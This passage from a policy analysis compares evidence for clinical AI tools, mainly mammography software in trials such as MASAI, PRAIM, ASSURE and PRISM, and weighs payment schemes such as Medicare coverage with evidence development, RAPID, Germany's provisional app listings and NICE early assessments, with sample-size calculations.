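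The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the 65 extra diagnoses were therefore probably cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening, or cancers that would never have caused any trouble. AI gave women earlier treatment in the first case and caused overdiagnosis in the second. The higher sensitivity doesn't show how many cancers were of each kind, because an overdiagnosed cancer also counts as a correct detection.

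The types of cancer found provide some evidence for each explanation. Radiologists using AI found no more low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. They also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without AI. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tend to grow slowly. The next screening round would help distinguish the two explanations, because if AI had caught cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in the women screened with it.

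The number of tumours larger than 20 millimetres is closer to an outcome that patients care about. Counting both those found at screening and those that appeared between screenings, there were 82 with AI and 96 without it. This 15 percent difference would be a real benefit if it held up, but it could also be chance. MASAI has not shown fewer deaths from breast cancer, and doing so would have required far more women and many more years.

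### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM is a larger study but provides weaker evidence. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites chose whether to read each mammogram with Vara's software. The analysis covers 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the software.

The program labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal, and it alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every eleven alerts. CAD's marks never led to diagnoses at close to that rate. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had labelled normal.

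After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists used Vara's viewer for mammograms labelled normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left the two groups with different proportions of cancers. The researchers adjusted for the software's label and gave most weight to pairs of radiologists who often read both with and without AI. Before the adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in several ways and got similar results each time, but their findings depend more on a statistical model than MASAI's, which need only a simple count. Some of the researchers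 also worked for Vara.

The extra cancers in PRAIM look more like those found with CAD. Radiologists using AI found 0.6 more in situ cancers and 0.4 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women, and only the in situ increase was statistically significant. They also found more grade 1 invasive cancers and fewer grade 3 ones. In MASAI, by contrast, only 23 of the 76 extra cancers were in situ. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so it cannot show whether the additional diagnoses prevented anything.

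PRAIM did not directly measure how much work AI could save either. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others, but easier mammograms would take less time anyway. The researchers also simulated an arrangement that no German clinic used during the study, in which nobody read the mammograms labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7 percent fewer mammograms to read and would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than without AI.

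AI scores can also help doctors choose which women should have another test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports new results from the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which studied women with a normal mammogram but a high AI risk score. Those who had an additional MRI had less than one-fifth the rate of "early detection failure" seen in those who did not. Because AI had selected all of these women, the comparison shows that MRI helps them, but not that AI is better than breast density or family history for choosing who should have an MRI.

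### Whether the results carry over to the United States

American facilities normally have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they could not cut their readings by 44 percent by adopting the Swedish method. They need to know whether that one radiologist does better with AI. MASAI did not directly test this, because it had no group in which a single radiologist read mammograms without AI.

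American radiologists also recall about one woman in ten, compared with one in fifty in MASAI, and women in the United States are often screened every year instead of every two years. Frequent screening leaves fewer cancers for the software to catch early. MASAI and PRAIM used two-dimensional images, but many American facilities now use 3D mammography, or digital breast tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices and already finds more cancers than two-dimensional digital mammography.

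ASSURE, one of the largest American studies, had favourable results. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared 370,692 3D mammograms from before five practices adopted DeepHealth's software with 208,891 from afterwards, across 109 sites in four states. Radiologists found 4.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before and 5.6 afterwards, an increase of 21.6 percent, and the recall rate rose from 10.6 to 11.1 percent. That is about six extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with the 157 that Fenton's group estimated for CAD in 2007. The increase in detection was similar for Black, Hispanic and white women and for women with dense breasts.

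The practices also had a breast specialist review mammograms that the software rated suspicious if the radiologist had not recalled the woman. This happened for 8 percent of mammograms. Louis and colleagues could not separate the effect of the software from that of the second opinion, so a facility that bought only the software might gain less.

ASSURE also compares two different periods, as Fenton's early studies partly did, so other changes between 2021 and the end of 2022 could have contributed to its results. In both periods the radiologists could still see marks from the old CAD system, ImageChecker. The researchers had no data on interval cancers or cancer stage. Seven of the nine researchers worked for DeepHealth or owned its shares, and the other two were its consultants. One of them was Christoph Lee, who had warned with Joann Elmore against adopting AI as hastily as CAD had been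 adopted.

Johns Hopkins got a different result with a slightly later version of Transpara, the product the Swedish radiologists used. Emily Ambinder's group compared 21,630 3D mammograms from 2022 and 2023, before the hospital adopted the software, with 24,520 from 2024 and 2025. A single radiologist read each mammogram. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 before and 7.0 after, and the recall rate was 12.3 percent before and 12.8 percent after. Neither change was statistically significant.

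This null result, published in March 2026, is a reason not to assume that the Swedish gains will transfer, but the study was too small to rule them out. With about 145 cancers before and 171 afterwards, the data are consistent with anything from a fall in detection of about 17 percent to a rise of about 30 percent, which includes the increases in MASAI and ASSURE.

The Johns Hopkins figures also suggest how American radiologists might be missing a benefit. The software's scores separated women well by cancer risk, but the radiologists did not recall fewer women overall. They recalled 8.5 percent of the women whose mammograms the software had rated low-risk. These nearly 1,300 women made up about 40 percent of all recalls, and only eight of them had cancer. The radiologists could have spared many women a false alarm by trusting the low scores more, though they might have missed some of the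 eight cancers.

Two smaller comparisons are more encouraging. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* describes a retrospective study of about 103,000 mammograms in which radiologists found more cancers with AI and did not recall more women. AuntMinnie's *Switching from CAD to AI improves performance of screening DBT* reports that after radiologists replaced their old CAD system with AI, the share of mammograms they judged abnormal fell from 9.6 to 7.3 percent, while the increase in cancer detection could have been due to chance. Neither study randomly assigned which mammograms the radiologists read with AI.

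### The trial that could settle it

PRISM is the first large randomised American trial of AI in breast screening. Elmore and the biostatistician Diana Miglioretti lead it, with $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds research comparing treatments and tests. UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives CAD as a reason for the trial. Hannah Milch, one of the investigators, says that this time the researchers want proof that AI works "before insurance potentially covers it".

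The trial should include about 400,000 mammograms, mostly 3D, from six medical centres in five states. A computer assigns each mammogram to be read with or without Transpara, and a single radiologist makes the final decision either way. BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* gives the start date as October 2025. The investigators expect data on cancer detection and recall by March 2028 and plan to finish in March 2030.

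In PRISM's AI group, the radiologist sees a page with the software's assessment before any of the breast images. CAD's instructions required radiologists to look at the images first, and radiologists in MASAI kept the software's marks hidden until they had done so. PRISM will therefore also show what happens when a radiologist knows the software's result from the start, which is the situation Elmore and Lee warned about.

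Even PRISM may leave the most important question open. The researchers will count interval cancers, but at the rate in the 2015 study of CAD, each half of the trial would have only about 160. A 12 percent drop, as in MASAI, would mean 19 fewer, and chance often produces a gap that large. A drop of a third would be much easier to detect. Women who return in the second year are randomly assigned again, so many will have one mammogram with AI and one without, which makes it harder to trace effects that take several years to appear.

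The trial's results should still be useful for payment decisions. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*, Milch expects them to inform insurance coverage. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has begun a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women over three years. But English programmes use two readers for each mammogram, so PRISM is the better guide for Medicare.

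### Women who pay for the software themselves

American clinics are selling AI readings to patients without waiting for PRISM's results or for insurers to cover them. RadNet, a chain of imaging centres that owns DeepHealth, began in 2023. Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service* reports that RadNet first charged $60 and later $40. Rayus Radiology also charges $40, and SimonMed Imaging charges $50, or $90 with an assessment of calcium in the breast arteries that may point to heart disease.

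KFF Health News' *Mammography AI Can Cost Patients Extra. Is It Worth It?* reported that 35 percent of women at RadNet accepted the AI service in early 2024, and RadNet (2025) told investors that the share had passed 45 percent. The company earned roughly $4 million from the service in the first quarter of 2025, which would be about 100,000 women at $40 each.

So mammography AI can spread without insurers paying for it, which weakens the claim that hospitals cannot adopt a tool until Medicare pays for it separately. But RadNet still charges patients $40 for each use, about twice what Medicare paid for CAD in 2003, so the incentive is much the same. Massachusetts General Hospital is a better example of adoption without a fee, since its practices use AI on mammograms and do not charge women for it. Constance Lehman, who works there and led the 2015 study of CAD, told KFF Health News that charging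 patients "isn't a model that will support equity".

The sales are not evidence that the software works either. RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) describes a study of 747,604 women at ten practices, 36 percent of whom had paid for the AI programme. Radiologists found cancer 43 percent more often in the women who paid, but DeepHealth's researchers attributed only 21 percentage points of this to the programme and the rest to higher-risk women being more likely to buy it. Women who paid were also recalled 21 percent more often. The study cannot fully separate the software's effect from differences between the women who chose it and those who did not, and the researchers hoped for randomised trials.

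A woman deciding at the reception desk whether to pay $40 for AI is also in a poor position to judge its value. Specialists disagree about whether it helps a radiologist who reads mammograms alone, as is usual in the United States, and she has about a minute to decide.

### Eye, heart and stroke software

Medicare does pay separately for several other tools, and their evidence reaches different rungs of the ladder that runs from accuracy to patient outcome.

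In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main accuracy study of the autonomous AI examination for diabetic eye disease. They tested the software prospectively on 819 people with diabetes at ordinary primary care sites. It detected 87 percent of those with disease that needed attention and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. CAD, the old mammography software, had no comparable study before its approval. In 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial with 164 children and young adults with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor went.

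In the trial, more patients had their eyes examined, which is useful because doctors can treat diabetic eye disease before it causes blindness. But part of the gain probably came from having a camera in the clinic. A clinic that took the photographs and sent them to a human reader might have done nearly as well. The patients were also 8 to 21 years old, much younger than most Medicare patients, and the trial did not measure their vision.

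**Blood flow from heart CT.** Randomised trials of FFRCT have measured patient outcomes, with mixed results. In the PRECISE trial, which Pamela Douglas and colleagues published in 2023, 2,103 people with suspected coronary disease had either usual testing or a new strategy. Under the new strategy, low-risk patients could go without a test, and the others had a CT scan, with FFRCT if the scan showed a narrowing. Within about a year, 4.2 percent of the new-strategy group and 11.3 percent of the usual-testing group had died, had a heart attack, or had an invasive test that found no serious blockage.

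Nearly all of that difference came from fewer needless invasive tests. Deaths and heart attacks did not differ significantly, and the trial cannot show how much FFRCT contributed, because the strategy also included CT scans and leaving some people untested. The British FORECAST trial of 1,400 patients, published by Nick Curzen and colleagues in 2021, came closer to isolating FFRCT's effect. Doctors who could use it sent about a fifth fewer patients for invasive angiography, but total costs, cardiac events and patients' chest pain were about the same. Patients may well value avoiding an invasive test, but the trial gives Medicare little reason to expect savings.

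**Coronary plaque analysis.** The evidence for plaque software is weaker. People with more plaque have more heart attacks, and a precise measurement may persuade a doctor to prescribe a stronger drug. But to show that patients benefit, a trial has to compare treatment guided by the measurement with treatment guided by the CT scan alone. The software company Cleerly set up a trial called TRANSFORM to count cardiovascular events in about 7,500 people with diabetes or related conditions. These participants have no symptoms, and Medicare pays for coronary CT mainly in people with symptoms, so even a good result would only partly apply to the scans Medicare covers.

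In a trial published in 2023, Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues introduced stroke-alert software at four Houston hospitals in random order. Among 243 patients with a blocked artery in the brain, doctors began the procedure to remove the clot about 11 minutes sooner once the hospital had the software. Faster treatment could plausibly improve recovery, but patients were not clearly more likely to live independently afterwards. Their odds of doing so were 1.3 times as high with the software, but the data were consistent with anything from less than half the odds to four times the odds. The trial was far too small to show whether the 11 minutes affected recovery.

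The comparison with CAD depends on whether a tool kept its advantage once doctors used it on ordinary patients, and whether it was widely adopted before anyone knew if it would.

| Use of AI | Best evidence | Does it repeat the CAD pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in programmes with two readers | Randomised trial: more cancers found, far fewer readings, no increase in interval cancers beyond the set margin | No, though overdiagnosis is still possible |
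| Mammograms with one American reader | Before-and-after studies with conflicting results | Cannot yet be judged; sales have run ahead of the evidence |
| Autonomous diabetic eye examination | Accuracy in clinics, and a randomised trial of completed examinations | No |
| FFRCT | Randomised trials: fewer invasive tests, no clear change in heart attacks or costs | No, but the benefit is narrower than the price suggests |
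| Plaque analysis | Accuracy and prediction of heart attacks | Partly: use is growing quickly before a trial has shown benefit |
| Stroke alerts | Small randomised trial: faster treatment, recovery uncertain | Cannot yet be judged on recovery |

None of these tools has failed in large studies as CAD did, and plaque analysis comes closest to repeating its history.

### The other cleared devices

These products are among the most studied, and most of the more than 1,300 AI devices with FDA authorisation have much less evidence. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, and only 12 of those studies were randomised. For 218 devices, the summary stated that the manufacturer had done no such study.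 In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), John Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 691 devices and found patient outcomes for fewer than 1 percent.

The summaries somewhat understate the evidence because they describe only what a manufacturer submitted before the FDA's decision and omit later trials, such as MASAI for Transpara. Many of the devices also do modest jobs, such as sharpening an image, for which a trial measuring deaths or strokes would make little sense.

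Even so, the good trials are specific to the product and the way doctors used it. Transpara's results in Sweden do not show that a competitor's mammography program works, and they did not reliably predict Transpara's own results in Baltimore. A billing code for AI on mammograms would normally cover all of these products at the same fee.

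## How payment rules can require evidence of benefit

Few companies will run a trial of patient outcomes if they can earn a fee without one. A payer can change this by paying for a limited time, on condition that someone collects the evidence, and stopping if the results are poor or never arrive. Medicare has paid for some treatments on these terms since 2005, and Germany and England have newer schemes. The success of all these schemes depends heavily on what happens when the evidence is late.

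### Coverage with evidence development

Under coverage with evidence development (CED), Medicare covers a service nationally, but only for patients in an approved study or registry. CMS uses CED when a service looks promising but the evidence is too limited to meet the "reasonable and necessary" standard. CED relies on a separate clause of the Medicare statute, which permits payment for services needed for research that the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality supports.

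CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development Guidance Document* (2024) lists what the agency expects of a study. The sponsor should register the study, give CMS the full protocol before starting, follow a schedule of milestones, and agree in advance how large an improvement would count as success. The patients should resemble Medicare beneficiaries, and the sponsor has to justify any study without a comparison group. The main measure should be an outcome that matters to patients. CMS may accept a surrogate measure if earlier studies that followed patients over time found that it predicted such an outcome.

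Coverage with evidence development (CED) has rarely led to a clear decision. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022), a review in *The American Journal of Managed Care*, traced all 27 CED decisions from 2005 to 2022.

| Result by 2022 | Decisions | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare kept national coverage and dropped the study requirement | 4 | 4 to 12 years |
| CMS revoked the national decision and left coverage to local contractors | 2 | 10 and 13 years |
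| CED still in force | 21 | Up to 16 years so far |

CMS counts only three in the first row. The two in the second row were not refusals either, because local contractors could still decide to pay. So in 17 years, no CED decision had ended with Medicare refusing to pay nationally because a study found that something did not work.

Four of the 27 decisions had no approved study. In one of them, CMS agreed in 2011 to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches under CED. No company stood to earn much from it, and nobody proposed a study. CMS gave up after ten years, during which Medicare patients had nominal coverage but almost no way to use it. CED worked better for implanted defibrillators, whose few manufacturers had a strong commercial interest in a registry. But hospitals found supplying the data burdensome, and they had good reason to leave the registry once CMS dropped the requirement in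 2018.

CED can also continue long after useful evidence has arrived. CMS has applied it since 2012 to transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), in which a doctor replaces a heart valve through a blood vessel (Cardiac Interventions Today, *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*). The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), a patient advocacy group, complained that there still seemed to be no threshold for ending the requirement, despite hundreds of published studies. In June 2026, CMS proposed ending the requirement for patients with symptoms and extending it to patients without symptoms (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026). CMS had finalised its decision by 11 September, when three medical societies responded in *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026).

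The 2024 guidance should help with some of these problems, because a study now needs milestones and a definition of success. But CED can begin only with a national coverage determination, and CMS has issued about eight of those a year. A company whose software already earns a fee through a billing code has no reason to request a determination, since CED would only add conditions. CMS could start one itself, but it would probably face opposition and perhaps a lawsuit. The law firm King & Spalding, which advises drug and device manufacturers, calls CED "of suspect legality" in *A Breakthrough for Breakthrough Device Coverage?* (2026). The firm cites a January 2021 opinion by the health department's general counsel, which the department later withdrew.

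### Faster coverage for Breakthrough devices

CMS has tried three times to speed up coverage of devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation. The first attempt, a January 2021 rule, would have covered them for four years without requiring further evidence. The Biden administration repealed it that November (Latham & Watkins, *CMS and FDA Announce New RAPID Program for Medicare Coverage*).

Its replacement, Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET), relied on national coverage determinations and CED. CMS (2024) expected to accept up to five devices a year and aimed to decide on each within six months of FDA authorisation. King & Spalding says that TCET did not produce a meaningful number of coverage decisions. CMS has now paused the pathway for new candidates.

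In August 2026, CMS proposed a successor called RAPID. CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Before the manufacturer begins its main clinical study, it meets the FDA and CMS together, and they agree on which patient outcomes to measure.
2. The study enrols Medicare patients and measures those outcomes.
3. If the device improves them, CMS proposes national coverage on the day the FDA authorises its sale.
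4. CMS aims to finalise coverage about 60 days later for Class II devices and 90 days later for the riskier Class III.

If important questions remain, CMS can still require coverage with evidence development, which it says should be time-limited. It took comments on the proposal until 13 October and will respond to them in a final notice.

RAPID would give a company a reason to measure outcomes before it starts selling, when a fair comparison is easiest. According to the American College of Radiology's *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period* (2026), makers of imaging AI would have to show clinical outcomes, not only better diagnostic performance. That is a much higher standard than a billing code requires.

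Very little clinical AI would qualify for RAPID. Newberger and Lenz (2026), in *RAPID Device Coverage*, point out that it excludes most devices that take the 510(k) route, which more than 40 percent of authorised Breakthrough devices have used. It also requires a type of FDA-supervised study that many Class II devices do not need. According to Orrick's *RAPID Response* (2026), a CMS official said that about 40 devices qualify and another 20 might. The device must also be separately payable, which would rule out mammography software as long as the mammogram's code includes it.

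RAPID is also voluntary. A manufacturer can withdraw before CMS proposes a decision if its data are insufficient or it prefers local coverage. Although RAPID rewards good evidence, a company with disappointing results or no evidence could therefore still seek payment through a code and a benefit category.

King & Spalding expects RAPID decisions to cover individual products, whereas CMS has usually decided on a whole class of treatments at once. Covering individual products would be useful for software in any payment scheme, because a company that paid for a good trial would not have to share its coverage with competitors that had run none.

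### Germany's provisional listings

Germany has gone furthest in paying for software before the evidence is complete. Since 2020, its public health insurers have had to pay for digital health applications (DiGA) on an official list. Most are apps or web programs that patients use themselves, for example to treat depression, obesity or back pain.

Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices reviews each manufacturer's application within three months. If a lower-risk app's benefit is not yet proven, the institute can list the app provisionally, and doctors anywhere in the country can prescribe it. The manufacturer then has 12 months to supply the proof, which can be extended to 24. Manufacturers of higher-risk apps must supply proof when they apply.

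GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of public health insurers, reports that the institute had listed 74 apps by the end of 2025. Fourteen had proved their benefit at the outset, and the other 60 were first listed provisionally. Of those 60, the institute had permanently listed 34 and removed 16, and 10 were still in their trial period. About one in five of the 34 kept their listing only for a narrower use.

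Germany reached a decision on 50 apps in little more than five years, and about a third of the decisions were negative. This is a far better record than CED's. Manufacturers had submitted randomised trials for all the permanently listed apps, according to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from their own association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung.

The pricing was much less successful. A manufacturer can set its own price for the first year, and these prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but insurers cannot negotiate it until the trial period ends, so in practice they keep paying the manufacturer's price and claim the difference back later. Negotiated prices averaged €227 for three months' use, 59 percent less than the same manufacturers had charged before. The insurers calculate that they overpaid by €56 million in apps'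 first years, and they cannot recover any of it.

Refunds from the second year on have also been hard to collect, because nine manufacturers had reported insolvency by the end of 2025. The worst case was sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine that cost €690. The institute removed it after 24 months for lack of proven benefit, but a court ordered the institute to relist it. The insurers kept paying until another court decision in January 2026. They may lose more than €10 million on this app because its manufacturer is insolvent.

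The insurers now want to abolish provisional listing, which seems excessive for what is mostly a pricing problem. The apps that failed cost them nearly €8 million in first-year payments, and about €25 million in refunds is at risk. Even if they recovered none of the refunds, the two sums together would be about 8 percent of the €400 million they have spent on all apps. BVMed, a trade association for medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and suggests that unclear or very high evidence requirements are partly to blame.

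Germany's timetable suits the products it covers because symptoms of depression, for example, can improve within weeks, so a trial with a few hundred patients can finish in a year or two. A trial of a mammography program could not show a reduction in interval cancers that quickly.

### England's early value assessment

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which treatments are worth using. In 2022 it began early value assessments, which are quick reviews of promising technologies that have limited evidence. NICE can recommend a product for use while hospitals collect more data, recommend it only for research, or advise against it. When it recommends early use, it also publishes a plan listing the missing evidence.

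In September 2023, NICE recommended more research before hospitals adopted software that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. In January 2025, it recommended four programs that help urgent care staff find broken bones, on condition that hospitals gather further evidence. A missed fracture usually becomes apparent within days or weeks, so using this software while gathering evidence carries much less risk than doing the same with the lung cancer software.

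An early recommendation from NICE does not require the health service to fund the product. A hospital must still pay for it from its own budget, as an American hospital does under packaging. This avoids Germany's inflated prices, but it also gives hospitals less reason to take part and manufacturers less money for studies. The scheme is too new for anyone to know how often NICE reverses an early recommendation.

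### Codes and prices that expire

Medicare's Category III codes and inpatient add-on payments are also temporary. But an expiry date leads to evidence of benefit only if someone must supply that evidence for the code or payment to continue, and neither has that requirement.

The original CAD fee also had an expiry date, but it continued under a new billing code without anyone having to show that women benefited.

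The schemes differ most in what happens by default:

| Scheme | Payment while evidence is missing | If no evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| CED | Only within an approved study | The condition stays until CMS reopens the decision |
| RAPID (proposed) | None through RAPID | No RAPID coverage, but local contractors may pay |
| German provisional listing | Nationwide, initially at the manufacturer's price | Removal after 24 months at most, apart from delays and court orders |
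| NICE early value assessment | From hospitals' own budgets | NICE reviews its recommendation |
| Category III code | A contractor's price, or nothing | The code lapses after five years unless the panel renews it |

Germany is the only one that combines broad payment with a deadline for proving benefit.

### How large a trial has to be

For breast screening, the main obstacle is the number of women a trial needs. Suppose 2.0 women in every 1,000 have an interval cancer within two years, and a new program would reduce this to 1.6, a fall of one-fifth. A standard formula gives the number of women needed in each group:

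n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the program, 0.0020, and p₂ is the rate with it, 0.0016. The 7.84 reflects two conventional choices. The trial should have only a 5 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference in either direction if the program has no effect, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction if the program lowers the rate to 0.0016. Statisticians call the second choice 80 percent power.

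The part in square brackets comes to 0.003593, and the squared difference is 0.00000016. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 176,000 women per group, or 352,000 in all. The expected number of interval cancers would be about 352 in one group and 282 in the other, so the trial's result would depend on a difference of about 70 women.

The number changes enormously with the size and frequency of the effect:

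| Difference the trial should detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Interval cancers fall from 2.0 to 1.0 per 1,000 | 23,500 |
| Interval cancers fall from 2.0 to 1.6 per 1,000 | 176,000 |
| Interval cancers fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, as in MASAI | 587,000 |
| Recall rate rises from 10 to 11 percent | 14,700 |
| Stroke patients living independently rise from 40 to 42 percent | 9,500 |

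The stroke row uses invented rates, but it shows that screening is an unusually hard case. Hospitals used the stroke software ContaCT about 98,000 times in fiscal 2022, and Medicare was already paying for it. Many of those patients probably did not have a blocked artery, but a trial could realistically have enrolled 19,000 who did within a few years.

### Pooling facilities and staggering the start

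The mammography trial is too large for any single clinic but would be easy to run nationally. If each facility screens 4,000 women a year, 88 facilities, or about 1 percent of those in the United States, could enrol all 352,000 women in one year.

Registries that already link mammograms to later cancers would make a randomized trial much cheaper, because researchers would not have to contact each woman to learn her outcome. Fenton's second study of CAD used such registries and had an ample sample size, but it did not use random assignment. Random assignment would be fairly simple to add, since a computer can switch the software on for one mammogram and off for the next. PRISM works this way, and its budget comes to about $40 per mammogram.

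Some tools are hard for a facility to switch on and off, such as an alert that changes how a whole stroke team works. For these, researchers can randomise the order in which hospitals receive the tool and compare hospitals that have it with those still waiting. Hospitals are easier to recruit because all of them eventually get the tool. Medicare could arrange this by starting payment at different hospitals on different dates.

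The disadvantage is that patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. In a simple trial that randomises whole sites, the required number grows by this factor:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per site, and ρ measures how alike they are, with 0 meaning no more alike than patients at different sites. With 4,000 women per site and a ρ of only 0.0005, the factor is 3, so the mammography trial would need about 528,000 women per group. Staggering the sites' start dates can offset some of this increase, because researchers can compare each site with itself before and after it starts, but they must then allow for other changes over time. For mammography, randomising individual women is better.

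### What a payer can learn sooner

The table of trial sizes also suggests that a payer could use earlier results. A trial can detect a one-point rise in recalls with fewer than 15,000 women per group, and within weeks of their screening. It can therefore detect harm from false alarms much sooner than a benefit from fewer interval cancers.

The number of invasive cancers found at screening is also available early. An increase could reflect overdiagnosis. But a radiologist generally has to find a cancer at the previous screening to prevent it from becoming an interval cancer, so software that leads to no extra invasive cancers being found is unlikely to reduce interval cancers much. Early measures therefore give Medicare better grounds for ending payment than for making it permanent. Medicare could use them to decide whether to continue the temporary fee until the trial's main result is available.

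### When the software changes after the trial

An AI program may have several new versions before its trial ends. The Bipartisan Policy Center says the FDA lets manufacturers plan some changes in advance, but their ability to update a model without a new submission is still limited. For most AI devices, nobody has to monitor performance after clearance. Medicare would discourage improvements if it paid only for the exact version in the trial, but if it paid for any later version, the trial might soon provide little evidence about the version patients receive.

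A reasonable compromise is to make the evidence required depend on the kind of change. For a routine update, the manufacturer could run both versions on stored mammograms from the trial, whose results are already known, and show that the new version misses no more cancers than the old one. CAD's early studies showed that this kind of test is weak evidence for a new product, but here it would only have to show that a small change did no harm. Facilities could then use the old version on a random half of their mammograms for a few months, use the new version on the rest, and compare recalls and cancers found. A new trial would be needed if the manufacturer changed the software's purpose or how radiologists used it.

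The same rule should apply to bad results. CAD's defenders could always say that the software had improved since the study. A manufacturer that believes this should be free to test the new version, but Medicare should stop paying the fee in the meantime.

### When everyone already has the tool

A randomised trial needs people who go without the tool, and they become harder to find as it spreads. If some patients in the comparison group receive the tool anyway, the difference between the groups shrinks. When a fraction c of them do so, the trial has to be larger by a factor of about

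1 ÷ (1 − c)²

If 20 percent of the women in a trial's comparison group use AI, the trial needs to be 1.6 times as large as it would if none did. If 50 percent do, it needs to be four times as large. By 2025, more than 45 percent of the women at RadNet's centres were paying for AI. A trial with that share in its comparison group would need to be more than three times as large.

Doctors may also come to believe that a tool works and refuse to withhold it. The 2022 review gives this as one reason nobody studied home oxygen. Fear of lawsuits can have the same effect.

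The best time to randomise is at the beginning, when few hospitals have the software and most would have to wait for it anyway. Coverage with evidence development (CED) is well suited to this in principle, because Medicare pays only for use within the study. If the tool has already spread, researchers can still compare two products, or two ways of using one, such as showing the software's result before or after the radiologist's own reading. They can also test switching the software off, though few hospitals may agree.

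### When payment is hard to stop

Medicare kept paying separately for CAD for almost ten years after the first large unfavourable study. Stopping earlier would have meant taking the fee away from radiologists and manufacturers who were used to it. German officials, by contrast, removed 16 apps, partly because the law made removal the default when proof of benefit was not provided.

The simplest remedy is to write the end date into the billing code, so that the fee stops unless CMS renews it. CMS should also publish in advance the result it will require for renewal. A manufacturer could still go to court, as sinCephalea's did, but would find it harder to argue that officials had changed the standard.

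A company may also be unable to return money that Medicare has already paid. Medicare could pay a modest price from the first day and hold the rest in a separate account, much as ACCESS withholds half its payment. The company would receive the rest if the results later showed that its product worked. This would have prevented most of the German losses.

Ending payment for diagnostic software is also easier on patients than ending payment for a drug or an implant, because it doesn't interrupt a course of treatment and a radiologist can read the next mammogram without the software. If Medicare ends the separate fee for CAD but keeps CAD as part of the mammogram payment, facilities that value it can keep using it.

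### A rule for CAD in 2001

Medicare had already used conditional payment when Congress created the CAD fee. From 1996, it paid for surgery to remove damaged lung tissue in people with emphysema only if they had the surgery within a research programme. The resulting trial randomised 1,218 patients, and results published in 2003 showed that the surgery helped some groups and harmed others. Medicare then covered it for patients likely to benefit.

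Congress could have attached similar conditions to the CAD fee. CMS's predecessor could hardly have done so alone, because the act required it to pay. The rule might have read as follows:

1. **Comparison.** Medicare pays for CAD only at facilities in an approved trial. A computer assigns each woman to a single radiologist with CAD or a single radiologist without it, and she stays in the same group for two yearly screenings. The facility receives the same $15 in both groups, so it has no reason to prefer one.
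2. **Measure.** The main measure is the number of interval cancers over the two years, taken from cancer registries. The researchers also report recalls, and count invasive and in situ cancers separately.
3. **Sample.** The trial enrols 176,000 women in each group, pooled across facilities. CMS checks the recall rate after the first 15,000 in each group.
4. **Deadline.** The researchers publish their results by 31 December 2005.
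5. **Default.** The separate fee ends the next day unless women in the CAD group had significantly fewer interval cancers and recalls rose by no more than one percentage point. Missing data count as a failure. CMS may grant one extension of a year, and only if enrolment is complete.

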